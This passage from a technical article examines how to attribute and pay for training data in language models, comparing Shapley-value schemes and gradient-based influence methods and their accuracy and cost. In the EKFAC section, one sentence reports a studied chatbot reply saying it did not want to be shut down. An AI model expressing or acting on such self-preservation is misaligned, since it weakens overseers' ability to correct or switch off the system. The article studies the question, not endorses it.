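Another experiment shows a weakness in using shares. Wang and colleagues asked the model for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four brand owners had supplied, and the owners' shares came out almost equal. They consider this reassuring because no owner benefits unduly. But dividing by the total hides how small the total was, so each owner would still collect about a quarter of the pool for a picture that none of them contributed much to.

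Wang and colleagues recognise that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once a developer uses only ratios, and they suggest another semivalue might suit royalties better. Their rule also breaks linearity by counting negative values as zero. An owner who scores 2 on one answer and −2 on the next would earn nothing if the developer added the scores before paying, but something if it paid for each answer separately.

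### How grouping changes the payments

The royalty share treats each owner's whole collection as one player. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that the payments then depend on how contributors group their data, even if nobody copies anything and no item is indispensable.

In a simple example, two publishers each supply two of four equally good articles. One article is worth 50 to the model, two are worth 75, three 90 and all four 100. If each publisher counts as one player, each gets 50 because their contributions are equal. The first publisher then moves its articles into two subsidiaries, one in each. The second publisher still counts as one player, and its two articles add 75 if it joins first, 40 if it joins second and 25 if it joins last. Its share is the average, 46.7, so the two subsidiaries together collect 53.3. Lee and colleagues call this a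 shell company attack. They prove that it raises the attacker's expected payment when, as here, each article adds less than the one before and the drops get smaller.

Their remedy, the Faithful Group Shapley value, pays each owner the sum of the Shapley values of the individual items it supplied. In the example, every article earns 25, and each publisher gets 50 no matter how many subsidiaries it sets up.

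Lee and colleagues show that adding up the values of a group's items is the only rule that meets five axioms. Linearity and efficiency carry over to groups directly. They restate the null-player and symmetry axioms to depend on the items inside a group. For instance, two groups must receive equal pay if they have the same number of items and each item in one has an equally useful counterpart in the other. The fifth axiom, faithfulness, requires a group's pay to stay the same however the other contributors divide their data.

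The remedy treats every contributor as already split into single items. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the model needs two parts from A and one from B. If each part counts as one item, A would receive two thirds of the value even under a single name, so A would gain nothing by splitting. The rule also needs a fixed definition of an item. If an item is a web page, a publisher can still turn one long article into five items by spreading it over five pages.

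To test the rule, Lee and colleagues repeated the logo experiment with 30 images from each brand, then split Google's images and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10. Under the original royalty share, the split raised the combined shares of Google and Sprite so much that each brand earned more than Vodafone from pictures of the Vodafone logo. The shares barely changed under the faithful version.

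They also valued the records of 442 diabetes patients, which they grouped in seven ways by sex, age and body mass. Each of three age bands ranked as the most valuable under at least one grouping when they used ordinary group values, but the youngest band always ranked first when they used faithful values. Payments to a demographic group would then no longer depend on how an administrator chose to group the records.

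Copying remains an unsolved problem for this rule because a copy enters the calculation as a new item. A newcomer, D, could scrape A's material and register it. In the earlier example, D would receive 20 under the Shapley value and 15 under the unscaled Banzhaf value. The unscaled Banzhaf value discourages people from copying their own work but still rewards them for copying someone else's. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before valuation, but doing so fairly requires knowing which copy came first.

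### The cost of trying every group

Computing exact Shapley values requires the utility of every possible group of contributors. Each new contributor doubles the number of groups, since every existing group can appear with or without the newcomer. Three contributors form 8 groups, counting the empty one, ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. If each group needs its own model, exact values for ten contributors would cost about $2.8 billion at Olmo 3's training cost, roughly as much as leave-one-out values for a thousand contributors.

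The oldest shortcut is to sample the orders in which the sources could join. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing language-model data, uses 64 random orders and estimates each source's Shapley value as the average value it adds across them. The method stores the utility of each group so that it never trains for the same group twice, and it replaces the full model with a proxy that takes less compute to train. For a hundred sources, this still means up to 6,400 training runs. To avoid recalculating the values for every new output, *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a second model, called an explainer, that predicts them without further retraining of the original model.

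Sampling becomes harder as contributors multiply, because the values themselves shrink. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, derive how fast. With many contributors, the Shapley value of one dataset comes close to

(number of items in the dataset / average number of items per contributor) × signal × *H* / *I*

where *I* is the number of contributors and *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*I* − 1). The signal measures how far the dataset differs from the general mixture in a direction that improves the utility. A large collection that looks like everyone else's therefore earns little, and a small but usefully different one may earn more.

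When the number of contributors grows from 100 to 10,000, a given dataset's value becomes about 53 times smaller. An estimation error that was acceptable before could now be larger than the payment. To guarantee that the error stays small relative to the payment, the number of sampled orders has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of contributors. Sampling did better than this worst case in a simulation with up to 3,500 contributors.

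The formula gives a quick reference value when exact calculation is impractical, but it makes the strong assumption that utility depends only on the mixture of the data and not on its amount. Under this assumption, doubling every contributor's data adds nothing, whereas language models do improve with more text. The simulation used artificial data and a simple formula for utility, and did not train a model.

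Other researchers try to avoid training a model for each group. In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) do this for image generators whose prompts name the contributor, such as an artist or a brand. To estimate the value of a model trained on only ten artists, they generate pictures with the finished model, using only prompts that name those ten, and score the results. After scoring several hundred such groups, they fit a decision-tree model that predicts the score of any group, and calculate exact Shapley values from this model.

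For a small image model with 20 contributors, scoring one group took 11 minutes instead of the 234 needed for retraining. Lu and colleagues then trained models on new groups of contributors and checked whether adding up the contributors' values ranked those groups correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the method scored 0.80 for one measure of image quality, against 0.48 for leave-one-out. For the aesthetic quality of paintings by 258 artists, it scored 0.39, while leave-one-out and the gradient-based methods were all close to zero. A correlation of 0.39 is a clear improvement but still a weak basis for dividing money.

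The shortcut assumes that a model trained on fewer artists would paint a given artist's pictures in much the same way as the full model. It therefore ignores what each artist's work taught the model about painting in general, which also contributes to the pictures it paints in other artists' styles. This omission matters even more for language models, because most of what a text contributes is probably general and few prompts name the author whose work helped.

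For language models, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut for one kind of post-training. It uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a mark for the better one. Under ideal conditions, training on one source shifts the relative log-probabilities of two answers by a fixed amount, regardless of which sources the model has already learned from. The shifts then simply add up:

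score of an answer for group *S* = log *p*₀ + sum, over each source *i* in *S*, of (log *p*ᵢ − log *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and *p*ᵢ is its probability after training on source *i* alone. Nine sources therefore require nine training runs instead of 511. The number of groups to score still doubles with each added source, but scoring takes far less compute than training.

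Real training is never ideal, so the researchers checked the reconstruction on four small language models with groups of three, six and nine sources. They compared the reconstructed scores with those of models trained on the same groups. The difference was at most twice that between two training runs on identical data. The comparison models had learned from the sources one after another, whereas a developer might mix them together. The method can only score existing answers and cannot generate new ones as a given group's model would. Its mathematics is specific to preference training, so it offers no such saving for the scraped text used in pre-training.

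## Estimating the influence of training text on a language model

Gradient-based attribution needs only one trained model, so the computation it requires grows with the amount of training text instead of doubling with each added contributor.

### The effect of one training step

The simplest estimate follows a single training step, as Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) do in *ALinFiK*. When the developer trains the model on one example, the parameters change by

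−(learning rate) × (gradient of the training example)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose someone wants to know how this step affected a query, meaning an output whose sources they are looking for. If the step is small, the change in the query's loss is roughly the query's gradient times the change in the parameters, multiplied entry by entry and added up. Putting the step into this sum gives

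fall in the query's loss ≈ learning rate × inner product of the two gradients

The inner product of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01 and the query's gradient is (2, 1). A travel guide in the training data has gradient (3, 1), so training on it lowers the first parameter by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. The query's loss changes by 2 × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.01) = −0.07. The formula gives the same reduction, 0.01 × (6 + 1) = 0.07. An atlas with gradient (−1, 2) has an inner product of zero with the query's gradient, so training on it doesn't change the query's loss. Training on a text with gradient (1, −4) would raise the loss by 0.02.

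TracIn, a method from 2020, extends this to a whole training run. It compares the two gradients at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, multiplies each inner product by the learning rate at that checkpoint, and adds up the results (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026). Early checkpoints help because a text's gradient shrinks once the model has learned what the text contains. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues used only the finished model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), and they suspect this is partly why they found fewer passages stating the most common facts. But each checkpoint requires computing gradients again for all the training text, and the developer must have kept the checkpoints.

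Most training software also modifies the plain step shown above by dividing each parameter's gradient by that gradient's usual size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate. Chang and colleagues applied the same correction when they compared gradients, and it improved their results.

### Correcting for the rest of the training data

The one-step estimate ignores how the other training examples would respond. An influence function takes them into account. Grosse and colleagues begin with a model whose average loss over *N* training examples is as low as possible. At that point the average gradient is zero, because the examples' pushes on the parameters cancel out. Giving one example a little extra weight, ε, upsets the balance, and the parameters move until

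*H* × (change in parameters) + ε × *g*(train) = 0

Here *g*(train) is the example's gradient. *H* is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the average gradient changes as each parameter changes. It measures the curvature of the loss. Solving the equation gives a change in parameters of −ε × *H*⁻¹ *g*(train), where *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Every example starts with a weight of 1/*N*, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/*N*. The query's loss then rises by approximately

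(1/*N*) × *g*(query) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(train)

where the dot stands for the inner product. A positive score means that the example helped with the query.

Curvature affects how far a parameter shifts when one example is removed. If many other examples depend on the parameter, the average loss rises steeply when it moves, so removing one example shifts it only slightly. Where the loss is nearly flat, a single text can shift the parameter much further. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by dividing each example's push on a parameter by the curvature, and it also allows for parameters that can compensate for one another.

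Suppose the curvature in the two-parameter model is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. Before the factor 1/*N*, the travel guide scores (2 × 3)/4 + (1 × 1)/0.5 = 3.5, and the atlas scores (2 × −1)/4 + (1 × 2)/0.5 = 3.5. The one-step estimate would have given the guide all the credit and the atlas none. The atlas gains because it affects the second parameter, which few other texts constrain. A payment scheme based on influence functions would therefore tend to favour rare material over material that many contributors supply, much as leave-one-out does.

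The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, that the loss is smooth, and that the change is small. The size of the change matters even in a model with one parameter that learns the average of ten numbers. If their mean is 5, removing the number 14 lowers the average to 4, and the influence function predicts 4.1. But if one contributor supplied half of the numbers, the predicted shift from removing them all would be only half the true shift. Adding up the scores of individual articles could similarly understate a very large publisher's contribution.

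Language models don't meet the first assumption. Grosse and colleagues point out that developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and that many settings of the parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. They replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature. The score then estimates how the finished model would shift if one example had more or less weight and there were a penalty for moving away from the model's current parameters and outputs. They therefore expect influence functions to miss some large changes during training, such as the formation of a new internal mechanism.

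### EKFAC and TRAK

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries. The gradient of a single training text has 8 billion entries and takes up 16 gigabytes, so storing the gradients of a million texts would take 16 petabytes. EKFAC approximates the Hessian in a form small enough to use, and TRAK shrinks the gradients.

EKFAC, which Grosse and colleagues adapted to language models, treats each layer of the network as independent of the others. Within a layer, every entry of the gradient is an input signal multiplied by an error signal from the output side. EKFAC assumes that the two kinds of signal are unrelated, so it needs only one table of how the input signals vary together and another of how the error signals do. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these two tables have about 34 million entries, compared with 280 trillion for the layer's part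 of the Hessian. EKFAC then uses the tables to choose a set of directions in which the parameters can move, and measures the curvature along each one separately, which corrects some of the inaccuracy caused by the assumption.

Grosse and colleagues found EKFAC about as accurate as older iterative methods that may need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient. But EKFAC doesn't store the training gradients, so it has to recompute them for every new batch of queries. To save time, Grosse and colleagues handled dozens of queries in one batch, and in some searches considered only texts that shared words with the query.

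Preselecting texts by the words they share with a query would be risky in a payment scheme. If the filter removed an author's text, the author would score zero even though no one had measured the text's influence. One query was a chatbot's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts included a scene with a lonely spaceship computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. They shared the query's theme but few of its words, so a word-based filter could have removed them.

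TRAK multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. Each entry of the short list is a random mixture of all the gradient's entries, and the inner product of two short lists is close to that of the original gradients. TRAK also estimates the curvature from the short lists. The developer can compute the short lists once, store them, and compare each new query with them. But Choe and colleagues calculate that the table of random numbers would take up 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and lists of about 4,000 numbers.

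### LoGra

The method that Choe and colleagues developed, LoGra, never builds this table or the full gradient. It shrinks the input signals and the error signals separately and only then combines them:

stored gradient of a layer = sum, over the tokens in a text, of (*P*ᵢₙ × input signals) ⊗ (*P*ₒᵤₜ × error signals)

*P*ᵢₙ and *P*ₒᵤₜ are two small tables of random numbers, and ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the tables could reduce each list of signals to 64 numbers. The stored gradient would then have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries instead of nearly 17 million. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the tables take up about 1 gigabyte.

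LoGra stores one such gradient for each training text, and the curvature calculated from those gradients. Choe and colleagues, who published the final version of their paper at NeurIPS in 2025, applied LoGra to GPT2-XL, Pythia-1.4B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The billion tokens they scored were a random sample of web text. Llama 3's training data is not public, so they had to assume that it included most of the sample. Even if it did, the sample would be less than 0.01 percent of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the model.

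Recording the gradients for Llama at the fastest reported speed would take about 59 hours on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. The gradients filled 3.5 terabytes, several hundred times as much as the text itself. Comparing the billion tokens with 256 outputs would have taken 11,300 processor-hours with EKFAC. LoGra would take less than two, because it compared almost 6,500 times as many pairs of texts and outputs per second, and it used a fifth of the memory. At $4 an hour, the price Choe and colleagues quote, the comparison would cost about $177 per output with EKFAC and 3 cents with LoGra.

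At the same speed, comparing one output with a full training set, such as the 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens of Olmo 3, would cost about $160. The stored gradients would fill 21 petabytes, and keeping them for a year at the storage price Choe and colleagues quote would cost about $5.5 million, twice as much as training the model. A developer could lower the cost per output by using larger batches of queries, or score only a sample of outputs, but no royalty on an ordinary chatbot answer could cover $160.

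Choe and colleagues tested LoGra's accuracy on much smaller tasks, where they could retrain models up to 1,800 times, using two image classifiers and GPT-2, an early language model. They removed the texts or images with the highest scores, retrained the model several times and measured how much its output changed. LoGra did slightly worse than EKFAC and clearly better than the plain inner product, TRAK and a method that compares the model's internal representations. They had no version of TRAK to test on the language model. They also checked whether the scores could predict the performance of models trained on random subsets of the data, and got similar results.

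With the larger models, the researchers could only judge whether the highest-scoring texts looked relevant. For example, one top text for Llama's answer about a product for manipulating dreams was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. Pythia's top texts often had no visible connection with its output, possibly because the output made little sense or the sample contained nothing relevant. A text may also have influenced the output in ways that people can't recognise, which would make a low or high payment hard to explain to its author.

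Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, try to reduce the computation needed for each query by doing most of it in advance. For each training example they want to assess, they continue training the finished model for a short time with slightly more weight on that example, and again with slightly less, and store the two resulting changes in the parameters. To score a new output, they run both altered models and compare the results, without computing a gradient for the query. They intend the method for a developer that wants to compensate a particular publisher, such as the New York Times. The method might suit a scheme with a few large contributors, but it would be impractical for millions of authors, since each stored change can be as large as the model. So far, they have tested it only on a classifier of handwritten digits with 110,000 parameters.

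### Why some texts score highly for everything

The inner product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions. In the two-parameter example, a text with gradient (30, −40) has an inner product of 60 − 40 = 20 with the query's gradient, nearly three times the travel guide's 7, even though the text's gradient points in a mostly unrelated direction. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine similarity, which is 0.99 for the guide and 0.18 for this text.

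Long texts often have large gradients because each token adds to the total. Texts that the model predicts badly, such as garbled pages, can have them too. Choe and colleagues found that such outliers frequently came top of the ranking whatever the query was. Their solution is to use relative influence, which divides a text's score by the square root of its influence on itself:

relative influence = *g*(query) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(train) / √(*g*(train) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(train))

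With relative influence, a text that changes the model a lot overall ranks highly only if its effect on the query is correspondingly strong. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, also uses relative influence to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the rankings.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of correcting for gradient length, using 5,415 factual prompts and all 365 million passages in their model's training data. The ten highest-scoring passages included at least one that stated the relevant fact for 1.5 percent of prompts without the correction and 39 percent with it. Their complete method, TrackStar, also gives less weight to features common to all the prompts and reached 51.5 percent.

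They then trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top passages. Passages from the uncorrected ranking raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 1.95 points for passages from the corrected ranking. The long passages at the top of the uncorrected ranking were therefore mostly noise, and the correction did not push down texts with a strong real effect.

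Some noise remains after the correction. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is in English, one of the highest-scoring passages was a web page that repeated a notice that an entry was available only in certain languages, including English. Each repetition added a little to the score.

Relative influence is better suited to finding relevant texts than to dividing money. Suppose a book chapter and a blog post have gradients in the same direction, but the chapter's gradient is ten times as large. The influence function predicts that removing the chapter would have ten times the effect of removing the post, but relative influence gives the two texts equal scores. A developer who ranked texts by relative influence would still have to decide how the size of a text's gradient should affect its payment.

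### Valuing data before training

The methods so far score data that the developer has already used. Pan and colleagues want a third party to score data earlier, so that the developer can buy only the most useful examples and divide a fixed sum among their providers in proportion to the scores. Their method, ALinFiK, uses the one-step estimate, averaged over a set of test examples that represent what the developer wants the model to do. Because computing this score for every example takes a lot of computation, they compute it for a sample and train a small language model of 110 million parameters to predict it from an example's text. The small model then scores the remaining examples.

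The approach assumes that gradients early in training resemble those at the end. Pan and colleagues support this with measurements on the Pythia models, where an example's gradient soon came to point in nearly the same direction at consecutive checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because small changes in direction between checkpoints can add up to a large one.

To test ALinFiK, Pan and colleagues mixed 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers with 5,000 that began with "Howdy!" and had science fiction as the answer. A good method should pick out these 5,000 when the goal is a chatbot that responds to "Howdy!" with science fiction. For a language model with half a billion parameters, LoGra found 3,512 of them among its top 5,000, ALinFiK found 3,310, and random selection found 439. ALinFiK found about 6 percent fewer than LoGra, but it took 12 minutes where LoGra took almost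 119 hours. LoGra ran out of memory on the larger models, at least on the single processor used in the test. In a separate test on the Pythia models, ALinFiK found only about 1,200 of the examples when it used an untrained model and about 3,000 when it used one trained for a thousand steps, so the valuer needs access to a partly trained model.

The test was also rather easy, since every valuable example started with the same word. Pan and colleagues ran a harder one with Wikipedia articles and a language model of one billion parameters. They removed the 10 percent of the data with the highest ALinFiK scores, retrained the model and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. ALinFiK had the largest effect, but all the effects were tiny. Perplexity rose by 0.29 percent, compared with 0.24 percent for LoGra and 0.10 percent for random removal.

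A more serious weakness for payment is that ALinFiK scores each example separately. If two providers offer the same text, both receive the full score, even though the developer needs only one copy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using the scores to price private data needs more research.

### Attribution without access to the model

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how contributors could check their scores without the model's parameters. A contributor, or someone working for them, trains a substitute model on the same data and calculates the scores from that. Zhang and colleagues calculated the substitute's scores with TRAK and measured how well predictions from those scores correlated with the real model's behavior after retraining on random subsets of its data.

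The real language model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. A substitute with the same design had a correlation of 0.169, and one with two thirds as many parameters had 0.165. A version with 3 percent of the parameters had 0.104, almost 40 percent lower than the same-design substitute. The smaller substitutes kept most of the correlation, but even the highest correlation was low.

In the image experiments, similar design mattered more than size. A substitute with the same design as the real classifier scored 0.324. One with a related design but 1.5 percent as many parameters scored 0.212, while a larger network with a less similar design scored 0.099. With a model that generates music, a substitute with half as many layers did almost as well as an exact match, but one with more layers did much worse. Zhang and colleagues also trained substitutes to imitate the real model's outputs, but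 this barely changed the results, probably because models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients. Being able to use a commercial chatbot is therefore not enough to reproduce its influence scores.

A developer may not need to finish training before calculating influence scores. For GPT-2, scores from the general model, before any fine-tuning on the test data, reached a correlation of 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model.

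All these experiments assume that the person calculating the scores has the complete training data. Zhang and colleagues expect transparency laws to make this access more common, but the European Union's AI Act, one of their examples, requires only a detailed summary of the data. A novelist who has only their own books could not train the substitute model.

### How much researchers have covered

| Work | Largest language model | Training data scored |
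|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 52 billion parameters | A fraction of the pre-training text |
| Choe and colleagues, 2024 | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens of web text |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens of pre-training text |

TrackStar is the only method in the table that has covered a model's entire pre-training data. That data came to 160 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of what the Allen Institute used to pre-train Olmo 3, yet the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

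Recent work has used larger models but mostly smaller datasets. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It starts from gradients like LoGra's and replaces each layer's gradient with two short lists of numbers whose products approximate it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut storage from 1,639 to 81 gigabytes with a small loss of accuracy. For Apertus, the most accurate version used 1.3 terabytes of storage and took 14 minutes to score a thousand outputs.

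Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compress the gradients even further in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. After shrinking a gradient, they keep only the sign of each number and an average size for each part of the network, which takes less than 16 kilobytes per example. On models of up to 32 billion parameters, their method reproduced uncompressed EKFAC scores about as well as other methods that used over 100 times as much storage. This comparison measures what the compression loses, so it would not reveal any errors in EKFAC itself.

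The largest model used for influence estimation so far has 110 billion parameters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran both EKFAC and a plain comparison of gradients on it with only four graphics processors. But each run covered 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about as much text as two or three novels. The runs were meant to measure speed and memory use, and provide little evidence about whose work had influenced the model.

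Better compression has made storage much less of an obstacle. At 16 kilobytes per passage, gradients for all of Olmo 3's pre-training text would fit in roughly 220 terabytes, if the passages were as long on average as those Chang and colleagues used. The developer would still have to compute every gradient once, which would cost about $1.4 million at LoGra's speed on an 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues say they have not yet tested their method on full pre-training data.

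## How well influence scores match the effect of removing data

The direct way to check an influence score is to remove the data, retrain the model, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Full training runs of large models take too much computation to repeat for this purpose, so nearly all the evidence comes from small models or short training runs.

### How a retraining test works

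The standard test, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well influence scores predict a model's loss after training on random subsets of the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, ran it on GPT-2. They split a set of Wikipedia articles into 4,656 chunks and drew 400 random subsets, each containing half the chunks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each subset and measured its loss on 481 other documents. They also predicted these losses by adding up the influence scores of the chunks in each subset. The score for each document is the rank correlation between the 400 predictions and the 400 outcomes, and the overall score is the average across documents. Because training involves chance, they trained on each subset 20 times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

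Rank correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the sizes of the numbers. It is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For *n* items without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two lists. If a method gets the order of four outcomes right except for swapping the middle two, the sum of *d*² is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

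Payment depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose that removing three publishers' archives would raise the loss by 1, 2 and 7 units, and that their influence scores are 2, 3 and 5. The rank correlation is perfect, but if a pool of $1,000 were divided in proportion to the scores, the publishers would receive $200, $300 and $500 instead of $100, $200 and $700. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave these shares unchanged, but it would raise the payments tenfold if the developer paid a set price per unit of influence. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) found that the predictions of TRAK and EKFAC did not even have the right order of magnitude.

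A low test score suggests that influence scores are inaccurate for individual authors as well as for groups. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the effects of separate texts add up, the ordinary correlation between estimated and true effects is the same for random subsets as for single texts. A correlation of 0.4 would then mean that the scores account for only 16 percent of the variation in what individual texts contributed.

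### Sources of error

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a text by measuring the effect of slightly reducing its weight and assuming that the effect is linear. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through the entire training run to calculate exactly how an output would respond to a tiny change in each text's weight, so the error that remains comes from the linear approximation. Its predictions were nearly perfect when the researchers removed 1 percent of the data, and got worse as they removed up to 20 percent. Chen and colleagues tested these exact scores on an image classifier, where the rank correlation fell from 0.91 with 1 percent removed to 0.78 with 5 percent. On a small language model, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

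The second source of error is that developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training would change the model even if no text were deleted. If someone deletes a text and trains the finished model further, much of the change comes from this extra training, which influence scores don't include.

A text can also affect the model differently depending on when it appears in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions use only the final model, so they cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of fine-tuning. A developer who used a newspaper's archive in both stages could not use these scores to pay a different rate for each stage.

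Finally, training runs differ by chance. According to *f-INE* (2025), influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. An author's royalty could therefore depend on that order. Averaging the scores from several trained models reduces this problem, but the developer has to train the extra models.

Chance also lowers the test score of a good method. Vary and colleagues give the relationship for ordinary correlation:

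measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance in outcomes caused by chance divided by the variance caused by the choice of data. The estimates of λ were 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one run per subset, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.24 for the classifier and 0.42 for GPT-2. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it, so future tests can take less compute and evaluate the methods more fairly.

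### What influence functions estimate

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why influence functions matched retraining for simple statistical models but not for neural networks. They trained five types of network to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained each from the same starting point with a single example removed, repeating this for 20 different examples. The rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in loss ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, so the predictions were practically useless.

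Bae and colleagues divided the discrepancy between influence scores and the effect of removing data into five parts. The three larger parts arise because retraining starts from scratch while an influence function describes changes near the finished model, because damping keeps the parameters close to their current values, and because training stops early. The other two, the linear approximation and errors in calculating with the inverse Hessian, were small by comparison. The same two parts were also minor in a small two-layer language model, where early stopping mattered most.

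The three larger parts are differences between two quantities, not mistakes in the calculation. Influence functions approximate what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it for a deleted text, one starts from the finished model and looks for the parameters that minimise

(average mismatch with the finished model's outputs) − (1/*N*) × (loss on the text) + (damping/2) × (distance from the finished parameters)²

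The middle term rewards the model for predicting the text badly, while the other two penalise it for any other change. Bae and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.99 when they compared the influence functions with this quantity.

They argue that this is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It's a weaker basis for payment, because an author who asks to be paid for a contribution presumably means the difference between this model and one never trained on the text. The response function describes how the finished model would change if it partly forgot the text and kept everything else. Grosse and colleagues adopted the response function as their target for language models, so their scores' agreement with it doesn't show that the scores predict the effect of retraining without the text. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally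 that researchers should choose the quantity they want before judging an approximation to it. Different definitions, even when computed exactly, can give different answers about who contributed most.

### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods retrace the steps of training instead of using only the finished model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of these methods on two simple image classifiers and two language models, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2-1B. They removed each example in turn from one training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same data in the same order, and measured the change in loss.

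They distinguish three levels of error. Configuration errors arise when the attribution formula assumes a different training procedure from the one actually used. Algorithm errors come from approximations such as the linear one. System errors come from sources such as rounding and minor hardware inconsistencies, which also affect retraining. These errors were relatively small.

The main configuration error concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing methods assume the plain step described earlier, but most developers use AdamW, which sets each step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example therefore changes later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect, and the rank correlation with the measured changes rose in every test.

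| Language model | Learning rate | Formula for plain steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the removal. In the image classifiers, the new formula ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, but its scores for examples from early steps were much less reliable. In a payment scheme, payments would be less accurate for contributors whose texts happened to come early in training.

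Deng and colleagues recommend matching the formula to the real optimiser. For choosing training data, they also recommend looking only a few training steps ahead, or further when the learning rate is lower. This is less useful for payment, since a contributor wants to know the effect on the finished model. Their estimate of each score's error may be more helpful. It needs no retraining, and in the image classifiers its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A developer could use something similar to flag scores that are too uncertain to base payments on.

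The test is too narrow for a payment scheme. It removes an example from a single training step, but a model may see a text several times, and a publisher's archive affects thousands of steps.

### One text against the noise of training

The figures from Vary and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how one text's effect compares with chance. If the effects of the 4,656 Wikipedia chunks simply add up and λ is 0.39, the standard deviation due to chance is √(0.39 × 4,656)/2, or about 21, times the standard deviation of single chunks' effects. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise only by the square root of their number, so reducing it to the size of one chunk's typical effect would take about 900 runs with the chunk and 900 without. A blog post makes up a far smaller share of a pre-training collection than one chunk does of the Wikipedia data, so its effect is probably even harder to detect.

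One reply is to hold chance fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

Attribution methods can't reduce the variation that comes from a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, because the data itself doesn't determine either. They can exclude this variation by fixing both and estimating how that particular model would have turned out without a given text. This suits payment in one respect, since a developer earns money from a particular model. But the score then depends partly on luck, so the same text might earn much more or less in the next model.

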